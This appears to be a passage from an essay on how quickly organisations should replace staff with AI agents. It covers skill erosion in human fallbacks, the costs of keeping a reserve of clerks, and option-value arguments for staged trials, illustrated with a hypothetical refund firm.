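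In the Careerminds survey, 32.9% of HR staff said their organisations had lost critical skills and expertise, 28.1% said the remaining staff couldn't fill the gap, and 54.6% said the technology needed more human oversight than expected. These answers are better evidence than the rehiring rates that cutting staff first makes failures harder to find, because they concern the people who would check the system and correct its mistakes. But the respondents answered from memory, and nobody checked their answers against records of errors.

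### Did any early cuts succeed?

Some employers say their cuts worked. In the same survey, 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, which is about 100 employers if the figure covers everyone with AI-led layoffs. 66.1% said AI had successfully replaced some of the roles, and only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. The company behind the survey helps employers handle layoffs and sells software for planning them, so it had little reason to make these results look good.

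The share of employers that came out ahead financially was 26.7%, slightly more than the share that replaced staff without trouble. But only 8.4% said the restructuring had delivered what it promised and that they would repeat it unchanged, so some employers apparently saved money on a cut and still wished they had done it differently.

Other evidence makes it more likely that some companies were right to cut staff early. If Gartner's forecast is right, employers won't rehire about 70% of the people AI replaced, although some of those cuts could still turn out badly. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) reports persistent productivity gains from AI, based on surveys of businesses worldwide, though such gains don't prove that a particular company was right to cut early.

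Small cuts probably succeed more often because a company can recover from its mistakes. A Gartner analyst told Angelo (2026) that AI-related layoffs looked like a "one-time exercise by many in small amounts" to test what AI could do. If the refund firm cut two of its 40 clerks too soon, the other 38 could still notice most of the agent's errors and take over some of its work.

Klarna arguably counts as both a success and a reversal. It says it hired only a small number of people, so most of its staff cuts may have worked. Outsiders can't confirm that without error rates for the work that AI took over.

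Named examples with good evidence are scarce. Reversals make news, while companies whose staff cuts worked have little reason to publish an audit. Employers who reported no problems in the Careerminds survey may have had good systems, or may have lost the staff who would have noticed any.

That suspicion has to have limits, though. If we count every reversal as a failure of layoff-first automation and every success as a failure nobody noticed, no evidence could count against the argument. An employer could test it by having independent auditors check random samples of work before and after a cut. If the argument is right, staff and customers will report a smaller share of the errors that auditors find, and errors will take longer to come to light. If neither changes, the people who left weren't finding much that others would have missed.

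## How long does a human fallback last, and what does it cost to keep?

A fallback can weaken even if nobody in it loses a job, but no general figure exists for how long that takes. Doctors in one study did worse without AI in the first three months after they began using it routinely, while another study found no lasting loss. An accounting firm that had automated a task for seven years was still relearning it about two years after dropping the software. For the refund firm, keeping six clerks on live claims costs €5,400 a week, and those clerks could find out that the agent was failing but couldn't take back its work.

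In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers automate what they know how to automate in industrial plants and aircraft, and leave the rest to people. Operators then step in only when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running, and they do it after long periods with little practice. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned running it by hand, but their successors can't. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

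### Four kinds of decay

A fallback decays when people leave, when the skills of those who stay fade, when their knowledge of the process goes out of date, and when nobody trains juniors. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of an accounting firm where all of this happened.

From 2008 the firm used a program that calculated how much value its clients' buildings, machines and other assets had lost and filled in the tax reports. The work is difficult because the figures for a company's accounts and for its taxes often differ. The program was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. In 2015 managers dropped the program to simplify the firm's systems, and the accountants had to do the work in Excel.

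The firm had relied on one accountant to keep up with the tax rules and teach the others, and that person left soon after the decision. Another, with 15 years at the firm, had forgotten how to do parts of the work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that a third had joined at about the time the program arrived and had never learned to do the work by hand. The rules changed often, but accountants paid little attention in training because they knew the supplier would update the program.

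Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. The old program had made an adjustment automatically, and nobody had made it since. Some of the accountants hadn't known it was necessary, so they hadn't asked for it in the new system. The firm had to pay the old program's supplier to help correct the reports. By mid-2017, after compulsory training and a lot of self-study, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

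The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. The accountants also disliked losing the old program, which may have influenced what they said. But the missing adjustment was a real error that went unnoticed for months.

### Do people lose skill if they keep doing the work?

The accountants had largely stopped doing the task themselves. Doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel still carry out every examination, so they still get much more practice.

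Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after AI came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

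Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error puts the true fall between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers didn't assign patients or periods at random. Differences in the patients or the season may have contributed, and three months is a short time in which to rule out either.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. Three got worse and three got better. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for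 differences in their patients.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Their sample was also small enough that their true rate could have fallen to about 23%, almost as large a drop as in Poland.

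Neither study shows what happens to a clerk at the refund firm who settles no claims for a year. The accounting firm study is the closer match, but it is the weaker of the two.

### A fallback can shrink without layoffs

If the refund firm stops hiring but lays nobody off, and one in five clerks leaves each year, it will have about 20 of its 40 clerks left after three years. The firm makes no announcement when the remaining clerks can no longer take the work back.

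Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that convincing AI output leads managers to believe they have replaced a skill when they have replaced only its visible results. They then hire fewer juniors, and years later there are too few experienced people to deal with unfamiliar failures. Rohde cites the software company Salesforce, which said that AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service. But Rohde draws on other research, mostly on software development, and doesn't measure how often this loss of skill happens. A shortage of juniors is also harmless if nobody will need the skill again, as with many skills that earlier machines replaced.

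### How much skill must an organisation hold?

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, offer a way to calculate how much checking skill an organisation needs in case its automated checker stops working. They measure skill by how well people tell wrong work from correct work:

d′ = z(share of wrong work caught) − z(share of correct work flagged by mistake)

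Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. The second term is needed because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Catching half of all errors while flagging 5% of correct work gives a d′ of 1.645, and catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate gives 2.926.

When sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add. An organisation can therefore calculate the trained skill it needs by squaring its target d′ and subtracting what untrained people and any remaining tools contribute. In Gan and Gan's example, untrained people contribute 0.25 and no tools remain. Catching 90% of errors then takes 2.926² − 0.25 = 8.31 units of trained skill, more than three times the 2.46 units needed to catch half.

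The skill also has to last until help arrives. If a share q of it survives each period, and new training first helps after L periods, then

skill held at the start ≥ required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

If 90% of skill survives each period and the training lag is four periods, the organisation must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37 times the skill it requires. It can start with less if people are already in training or if staff regain skill by working through the outage.

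A better checker can lead an organisation to hold less skill. Gan and Gan assume that people also catch some errors while the checker works. Once the checker catches nearly everything, extra human skill prevents fewer errors, so paying for practice makes less financial sense. This happens even if managers foresee the loss of skill and the organisation bears the full cost of every error. In the paper's example, three organisations differ only in the quality of their checkers, which have worked without interruption for a long time before they fail:

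| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long series of working periods and outages, the organisation with the best checker still does best on average, missing 8.8% of errors compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. This assumes that errors are equally common in both kinds of period. If a software change disables the checker and introduces new errors at the same time, the lowest share of errors caught matters more than the average. The organisation with the best checker could guarantee that it always catches at least half of errors, but this would raise its costs by about 15%.

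Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and no study has yet isolated the effect in a real organisation. Better technology need not erode useful skill, because training can replace the practice that automation removes, and some skills may fade slowly. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by finding patterns that only an expert can interpret. An organisation can check for this by testing its staff with and without the tool. If the most skilled people gain more from the tool, it complements their skill. In the model, technology can also complement skill when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms and catches fewer than half of errors, because each extra piece of evidence then helps more than the last.

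### Does skill return when the system goes?

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that switching off an AI system doesn't restore the skill it displaced. The paper's two main cases provide no evidence for this. Amazon never disclosed how its abandoned recruiting tool had affected its recruiters' judgement, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was about officials wrongly accusing families of fraud, not about officials losing their skills. Frimpong relies on older research for evidence of skill loss, including the 2018 paper on the accounting firm.

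That firm's experience supports a narrower claim. The accountants' skill didn't return by itself, but training and practice restored much of it. This fits the model, in which the organisation with the best checker goes from catching 21.5% of errors to 71.5% in ten periods. It recovers that fast because it starts rebuilding at once and each period's training takes effect in the next. The main concern for a firm is how much goes wrong during the recovery.

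Frimpong also warns that a system can still affect records and procedures after it is withdrawn. If the refund agent had wrongly labelled honest customers as likely fraudsters, returning clerks would see those labels and might refuse the customers' claims. The firm should therefore record which entries came from the agent. It should also keep the agent's past decisions readable, because the accountants relearned some of their work by studying the old program's records.

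### What would a reserve cost the refund firm?

Business cases for automation usually leave out the cost of a fallback. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a scoring system, developed at the Santander AI Lab, that includes it. The system scores each job from 0 to 1 on several risks, and people keep the job if its score for lost know-how or weaker resilience reaches 0.70. The weights are the lab's own judgement. In one example, a loan-approval job with no manual fallback scores 0.61 for weaker resilience, which is below the threshold, so a passing score doesn't mean that people could take the work back.

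The refund firm's six clerks settle 1,500 claims a week for €6,000, and the agent would settle them for €600. Keeping this reserve therefore costs €5,400 a week, or 15% of the €36,000 labour saving from full automation. The clerks' claims also provide a comparison group. If two of the six audit instead, they can fully check 250 claims a week, but the agent then settles another 500 claims and the reserve's weekly cost rises to €5,600.

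Six clerks, at about €281,000 a year, are expensive if they are kept only to detect errors. If the agent has a 10% error rate, it loses the firm €10,200 a week on the other 8,500 claims, so keeping them pays for itself only if it means the agent is stopped about 28 weeks sooner. Two auditors would find most faults of that size nearly as quickly.

Six clerks are far too few to take the work back. If the firm withdraws the agent, 8,500 claims a week go unhandled. If it hires three clerks a month, the backlog reaches about 230,000 claims, not much less than the 250,000 in the earlier example with four clerks. Commonwealth Bank avoided this problem because its staff hadn't yet left.

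The firm can do more by changing the work. Gan and Gan point out that during an outage an organisation can delay decisions, suspend a service or tolerate more mistakes of one kind. The refund firm could temporarily pay every claim under €30 without checking it. Suppose 6,000 of its 10,000 weekly claims are that small, with an average value of €20, and the firm owes nothing on 20% of them. It would then pay €24,000 a week in refunds it didn't owe, the same amount it would cost to have clerks settle those claims. These undue refunds would increase as dishonest customers found out.

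Only 4,000 claims a week would then need a clerk, and 16 clerks could keep up. If the firm started with six and added three a month, the backlog would peak at about 24,000 claims instead of 230,000. If the first new clerks took three months longer to train, the backlog would peak at about 56,000. Both figures depend on the firm having written and tested the emergency rule in advance.

### Keeping people in practice

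The refund firm has four ways to maintain its fallback, and they address different weaknesses:

| Method | What it maintains | Main weakness | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live claims for six clerks | Skill and current knowledge | Too few people to take the work back | €5,400 |
| Rotation through the same six posts | Skill in a much larger group | The others need useful work elsewhere | €5,400, plus disruption |
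| Drills without the agent | Knowledge of what would go wrong | Little practice for each person | A day's delay for most claims |
| Recall agreements with 20 former clerks | Extra people in an emergency | Some won't come back | €1,900 |

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Some regulators now require regular practice. Gan and Gan report that US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

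Recent practice may matter more than long experience. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. But practice can lapse if nobody records it. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

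Rotation could keep many more people in practice for almost the same money. Six posts provide 390 working days a quarter, or nearly ten days for each of the 40 original clerks, which is more than the reactor operators' seven shifts. Nobody knows whether ten days is enough for refund claims. The firm would also need enough other work to fill 34 posts, and the clerks' new departments would have to release them all at once if the fallback were needed. If the firm can meet those conditions, rotation is probably the best of the four methods.

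A drill shows whether the fallback works. The firm could switch the agent off for one day a quarter and have the clerks settle claims from the original documents. Six clerks would settle 300 of the day's 2,000 claims, and the rest would wait until the agent was switched back on. A drill can also expose expired passwords or outdated instructions.

The firm could use the same day to test the clerks on a mix of correct and wrong settlements. One test with 100 of each is too small to reveal gradual skill loss, according to Gan and Gan, so the firm should combine results from several drills. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault in a drill, and recommended teaching general ways of solving problems instead of fixed responses.

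Under a recall agreement, former clerks promise to return if the firm needs them. Suppose the firm pays 20 of them €50 a week each, plus €200 each for a monthly refresher day, or about €1,900 a week in total. If ten return, that brings the firm up to the 16 clerks its emergency rule requires. Keeping ten more clerks on live claims instead would cost €9,000 a week. But former clerks may have jobs they don't want to leave, and if a supplier withdraws an AI model from all its customers, other firms may be trying to hire the same people.

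None of these methods supplies new clerks. If one in five leaves each year, the firm has to train about one a year to keep six clerks. Beginners need simple claims to learn on, and those are the claims the agent handles best.

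## When is it better to move faster?

An organisation should move faster when it can find and undo an AI agent's mistakes quickly and easily, and when its current process is expensive or works badly. It should move slowly when errors are severe or stay hidden, or when automating means losing the people who could take the work back. Staging takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if the results might change what the organisation does.

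### The case for speed

Slow trials can report on systems that nobody uses any more. In June 2026 the physician Vinay Prasad criticized a *Nature Medicine* paper that compared the accuracy of Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and two medical reference tools. He called the paper "already obsolete" because the researchers had last tested the products in February, and he said academic medicine was too slow to study them. The Swedish mammography trial took almost five years to report its main result, and by then a newer version of its software was available.

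The research group METR measures AI progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a company spent a year testing an agent, its results would describe a model whose successors could handle tasks about ten times as long.

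Waiting also costs money. If the refund agent is as accurate as the clerks, the firm gives up €36,000 for each week it delays full use. Over a six-month rollout, that comes to about €940,000, less whatever the agent saves in the early stages. An agent with a 10% error rate loses the firm €12,000 a week at full volume, so it would have to run for more than a year to lose as much as the delay costs. Running two processes is also expensive, and even a reserve of six clerks costs €5,400 a week.

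A gate can also be too strict. An agent with a 4% error rate costs €2.80 per claim, compared with €5.20 for the clerks, but it would almost never pass an audit that allows 20 errors in 1,000 claims. If the audit allowed 60 errors, this agent would pass nearly every time, while only about 1% of agents at the 8% break-even point would pass. The stricter audit protects customers, since the agent would make 200 more errors a week than the clerks, but the firm should know that this protection costs it €24,000 a week in lost savings.

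People also make mistakes, sometimes more than AI does. In the customer-support comparison described earlier, interactions in the control group were nearly three times as likely to contain an error as those the AI agent handled, so each week of delay would have left customers worse off.

Some executives want to change the whole organisation at once. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes his claim that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools "can do more and do it better". According to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*, Dorsey decided against cutting gradually over months or years because he thought repeated cuts would destroy morale. He admitted that such a large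 cut carried risk, but said that standing still did too.

Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). If he is right, a company that waits will have to compete with rivals that have already lowered their costs.

A company that automates piece by piece may also never redesign its work. For example, the refund firm's clerks work from a claim form, but an agent connected to the warehouse could pay customers as soon as their returned goods arrived, without a form. If the firm keeps the form so that the clerks and the agent can handle the same claims, it only makes the old process cheaper.

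### Where the case is weaker

The refund firm saves €36,000 a week only if it stops paying its clerks for this work. Once they have left, it can't stop a bad agent without creating the backlog described earlier. If it keeps them, it can stop the agent in a minute, but it saves nothing until they have other useful work. The comparison between €940,000 and €12,000 a week leaves out this tradeoff.

Dorsey's point about morale is a reason to make one cut instead of several, but it doesn't settle when to make it. A company could test its agents for six months and then make a single cut, although some good employees would probably leave while they waited for the result. Fortune (2026) agreed with Dorsey about morale but noted that a big cut can also be a bad one, as when Elon Musk fired employees at X and then hired some back. Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next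 day, which shows what investors expected but not whether the AI could do the work.

Whether competition is a reason to move faster depends on the market. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, accepts that a company may have to invest quickly to pre-empt a competitor, for instance in a market only large enough for one firm. In refund handling, by contrast, a rival that automates first has lower costs for a while, but a firm that waits can copy it later and avoid its mistakes.

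The worry about half-converted organisations is more serious, because a company with a comparison group does have to keep running its old process. One answer is to convert a small part of the business completely. The refund firm could abolish the claim form for shoes and keep it for everything else. The comparison would be less exact, since people who return shoes may differ from other customers, but the firm would learn what a redesigned process can do.

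### Does rapid improvement make trials useless?

METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, doesn't measure what the refund firm most needs to know. Today's models fail at refund claims because they misread a document or don't know an unwritten rule. Task length isn't the cause, since a clerk settles a claim in under ten minutes. The 50% threshold is also too low, because the firm can't use an agent that gets half its claims wrong.

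METR's estimate of the rate of improvement looks more reliable than its exact time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR had systematically misjudged how long people take to do the tasks.

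Progress on real work may be slower than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google reports. Naam had to derive the benchmark estimates from another index, so the ratios are rough, but only enormous errors in that step could explain the whole gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. It warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

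Expected improvement in agents can also be a reason to wait. If next year's agent will be much better, the firm gains less by reorganising itself around this year's. It also has less reason to accept a 10% error rate now if the rate is likely to fall to 5% by summer.

Much of what a firm learns from a trial remains useful after the agent it tested is obsolete. The refund firm will still know how often its clerks make mistakes, what an error costs and which kinds of claim cause trouble. When a new version arrives, the firm only has to audit the new agent's decisions. If the agent ran in shadow mode on every claim, seventeen full-time auditors could check 2,100 of its decisions in a week.

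The firm can't detect every harm sooner by employing more auditors. A loss of customers, for example, takes months to show up. The right length for a trial therefore depends more on how long the harm takes to appear than on how fast AI improves.

Organisations that want a comparison group should set one up early, because people may later refuse to work without AI. METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced software developers by about 20%, and it began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR (2026) considers the new results unreliable for that reason. It thinks the refusals probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

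Some critics of slow research want a different kind of research rather than less of it. In *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, Beger expects hospitals to replace one-off tests of AI with continuous evaluation, much as they already monitor the safety of drugs on the market. The law professor Julia Powles told Axios that without independent studies, the only checks on AI development are inside the companies (*AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, 2026). If the refund firm skips its own trial, it has a smaller version of this problem, because it has only the supplier's figures.

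### Is self-checkout a fair guide?

Self-checkout makes automation look worse than it is in one respect, because it gave the work to customers, some of whom gain by doing it badly. An AI agent that pays a wrong refund doesn't keep the money. Dishonest customers can still look for false claims that the agent will accept, but replacing a clerk with an agent doesn't by itself give most customers a chance to steal.

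AI agents change so quickly that a firm can't use the results of a two-year trial. Self-checkout machines changed slowly enough that a retailer could have studied them for that long and still used what it learned. This favours shorter trials for AI agents, repeated when the agent changes.

Retailers needed time to install machines, which gave them a chance to notice problems even when they hadn't planned for one. A firm can expand software from handling 5% of claims to handling all of them in an afternoon, and can switch back just as quickly if it still has its clerks. The lack of equipment is therefore a reason to move faster only if an organisation has kept its staff. Otherwise, it is a reason for caution.

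An agent can also repeat one mistake thousands of times. Suppose it misreads a rule that applies to 3% of claims and gets 300 claims a week wrong. A single clerk with the same misunderstanding would get seven or eight wrong. But the agent's mistake is much easier to find. A random audit of 100 claims a week has a 95% chance of including at least one of the agent's errors and only a 7% chance of including one of the clerk's. Once the firm knows about the agent's mistake, it can correct the instruction and search its records for every affected claim. Moving faster is therefore safer for a firm that audits weekly than for one that relies on complaints, which could repeat the same mistake for months.

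The refund agent has no equivalent of a stock count, which is a stronger reason for caution. Retailers counted late and learned little about causes, but they did eventually find that goods were missing. When the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim, the firm's bank balance still matches its payment records, and the firm has slightly more money than it should. If shops took years to notice losses that appeared in their own accounts, a firm could take longer to notice errors that make its accounts look better.

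Self-checkout is a useful example of how organisations overlook the cost of automation, but it is a poor basis for estimating that cost for AI agents.

### So-so automation

Economists have used self-checkout to illustrate a different problem, which is that automation can replace workers without raising productivity much. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) divides the effect of automation on workers into two parts. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which reduces the demand for labour. They can also make production cheaper, which lets companies expand and hire people for other tasks. If the productivity gain is small, the first effect is larger and the demand for labour falls.

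Acemoglu and Restrepo worry less about brilliant technologies than about *so-so technologies*, which displace workers while raising productivity only slightly. MIT Sloan gives self-checkout and automated telephone service as examples. In *Study: Automation drives income inequality* (Dizikes, 2022), Acemoglu calls self-checkout "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device". But many customers choose the machines, which suggests they get some benefit, such as a shorter queue, that productivity figures may miss.

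The refund firm can't tell from its wage bill whether its agent is so-so. Including errors, an agent with a 7% error rate costs €4.60 per claim, which is €0.60 less than the clerks, while one with a 2% error rate costs €1.60, which is €3.60 less. Both eliminate 40 jobs and cut labour costs by €36,000 a week, but the net saving is €6,000 a week with the first and €36,000 with the second. Delaying the first agent by a month costs the firm about as much as delaying the second by five days.

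The case for speed is therefore weakest for systems whose only apparent benefit is a lower wage bill. A later study by the same two economists suggests that such systems are common. They found that companies had often automated the wrong jobs, which offset 60–90% of automation's productivity gains, according to MIT Economics' *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*.

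### What is it worth to keep an option open?

Economists can put a value on postponing a decision that nobody can reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this for wild land. An owner who builds on it can't restore it, while an owner who waits can still choose after learning more. The value of being able to choose later is

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

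where D and P are the future benefits of developing and preserving the land, and E is the average over everything that might happen. In the first term the owner learns which is better and then chooses, and in the second the owner chooses beforehand. Choosing with more information is never worse on average, so the difference can't be negative. The value exists only if three conditions hold, according to the OECD: the future is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

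Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment. In an example by Pindyck, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but from next year on the price will be $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the company should wait. If the factory cost less than $642, the company should build immediately, because it would lose more in sales by waiting than it would gain by avoiding a bad investment.

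Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories have the same mathematical form. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, added that they measure slightly different things. Arrow and Fisher's value is what someone who has already decided to wait gains by learning, while Dixit and Pindyck's is that gain minus the cost of waiting. In the widget example, learning the price is worth about $114 and starting a year late costs about $27, so waiting is worth $86 more than building now (the figures are rounded).

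Fisher also makes clear that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Widget prices become known whether or not the company acts, but the refund agent's error rate does not. A firm that waits a year without running the agent on its own claims loses the year and learns little, so it needs a stage that produces evidence about the error rate.

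Suppose the refund firm can either commit fully, which means giving the agent every claim and letting the clerks go, or run a staged trial first. The results, in thousands of euros, are:

| | Agent works | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Commit fully now | gain 100 | lose 200 |
| Run a stage first | gain 85 | lose 20 |

The stage costs 15 if the agent works, because the savings start later and the firm has to pay for audits. If the agent fails, the stage limits the loss to 20. When *p* is the probability that the agent works, the average results are

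commit: 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*)

stage: 85*p* − 20(1 − *p*)

At 80% confidence, committing is worth 40 and staging is worth 64. Staging is better than committing until *p* reaches about 92%, and a manager who has seen only the supplier's demonstration can hardly be that confident. Below about 19%, even a stage isn't worth running, and the firm should leave the work with its clerks.

Now suppose that failure after full commitment costs only 30, perhaps because another company can take over the claims at short notice. Staging then beats commitment only when *p* is below 40%. In general, it wins when

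*p* < A ÷ (A + G)

where A is the loss that staging avoids if the agent fails, and G is the gain it gives up if the agent works. With the expensive failure, this is 180 ÷ (180 + 15), or 92%. With the cheap one, it is 10 ÷ (10 + 15), or 40%. The firm's confidence in the agent hasn't changed, but failure is now so cheap that the trial prevents little harm.

### What if the trial gives the wrong answer?

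These calculations assume that the stage always reveals whether the agent works. A real trial can pass a bad agent if its serious fault doesn't occur during the trial. It can also reject a good agent, as the gate of 20 errors in 1,000 often does.

Suppose a bad agent that passes costs the firm the full 200, and a good agent that fails the trial earns it nothing. The range of confidence in which staging is the best choice then shrinks:

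| Quality of the trial | Staging is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| Always right | 19% and 92% |
| Passes one bad agent in four | 43% and 90% |
| Passes one bad agent in four and rejects one good agent in five | 49% and 81% |
| Passes every agent | Never |

How confident a firm must be in the agent to skip the trial hardly changes if the trial misses some bad agents. Those misses matter much more to a firm that doubts the agent. If the firm is 30% confident in the agent, a perfect trial is worth running, but one that misses a quarter of bad agents isn't, because too many of the agents it passes will be bad.

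One argument for moving faster is that trials test obsolete systems. If the supplier replaces the agent after the trial, the result is weaker evidence about the agent the firm will use. The firm may reject a good new version because the old one failed, or deploy a worse one because the old one passed. Both risks make staging less valuable, but the firm can reduce them with a short trial of each important new version. A trial that passes everything is the worst choice, because it delays deployment without changing the firm's decision.

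### When should an organisation go fast or slow?

The same formula shows which conditions favour speed. Anything that makes failure cheaper reduces A, and anything that makes delay more expensive increases G:

| | Go faster if | Go slower if |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Clerks can take the work back the same day | The clerks have left, or the action is irreversible |
| Detection | Audits find most faults within a week | Faults take months to appear |
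| Size of errors | Most cost a few euros | One could cost thousands |
| Existing process | It is slow, expensive or often wrong | It already works well |

A poor existing process can make it better to move faster. If the refund firm's clerks got 12% of claims wrong instead of 2%, each claim would cost €11.20, and even an agent with a 10% error rate would save €48,000 a week. The firm would still want to audit the agent, but it would be foolish to wait for one that matched the accuracy of clerks with a 2% error rate.

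One bad condition can outweigh several good ones. Quick detection doesn't help much once the agent has emailed bank details to a stranger, and small errors can add up to a large loss if nobody notices them for a year. So the firm should set the pace separately for each type of work. It might let the agent settle simple refunds under €50 after a few weeks, but spend a year testing whether it can refuse large claims.

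The firm should also check whose losses it has counted. If a customer gives up after a wrong refusal, the firm may lose nothing, but the customer loses the refund. A calculation that counts only the firm's losses will therefore favour speed. When the people harmed by the errors had no say in the decision, the firm should include their losses in A, even though it will never have to pay for them.

The refund firm can also introduce the agent quickly but cut staff more slowly. Beger advises hospitals to ask what a tool would cost to undo before they are locked in, and for the refund firm most of that cost comes from losing its clerks. Suppose it gives the agent every claim at once but keeps the clerks for the first few months. If the extra wages cost 10 and a failure costs another 30, the firm gains 90 if the agent works and loses 40 if it fails. This is better than a staged trial if the firm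 is more than 80% confident that the agent will work, and better than full commitment if it is less than about 94% confident. A firm that is fairly sure of its agent can therefore hand over the work quickly if it delays the staff cuts.
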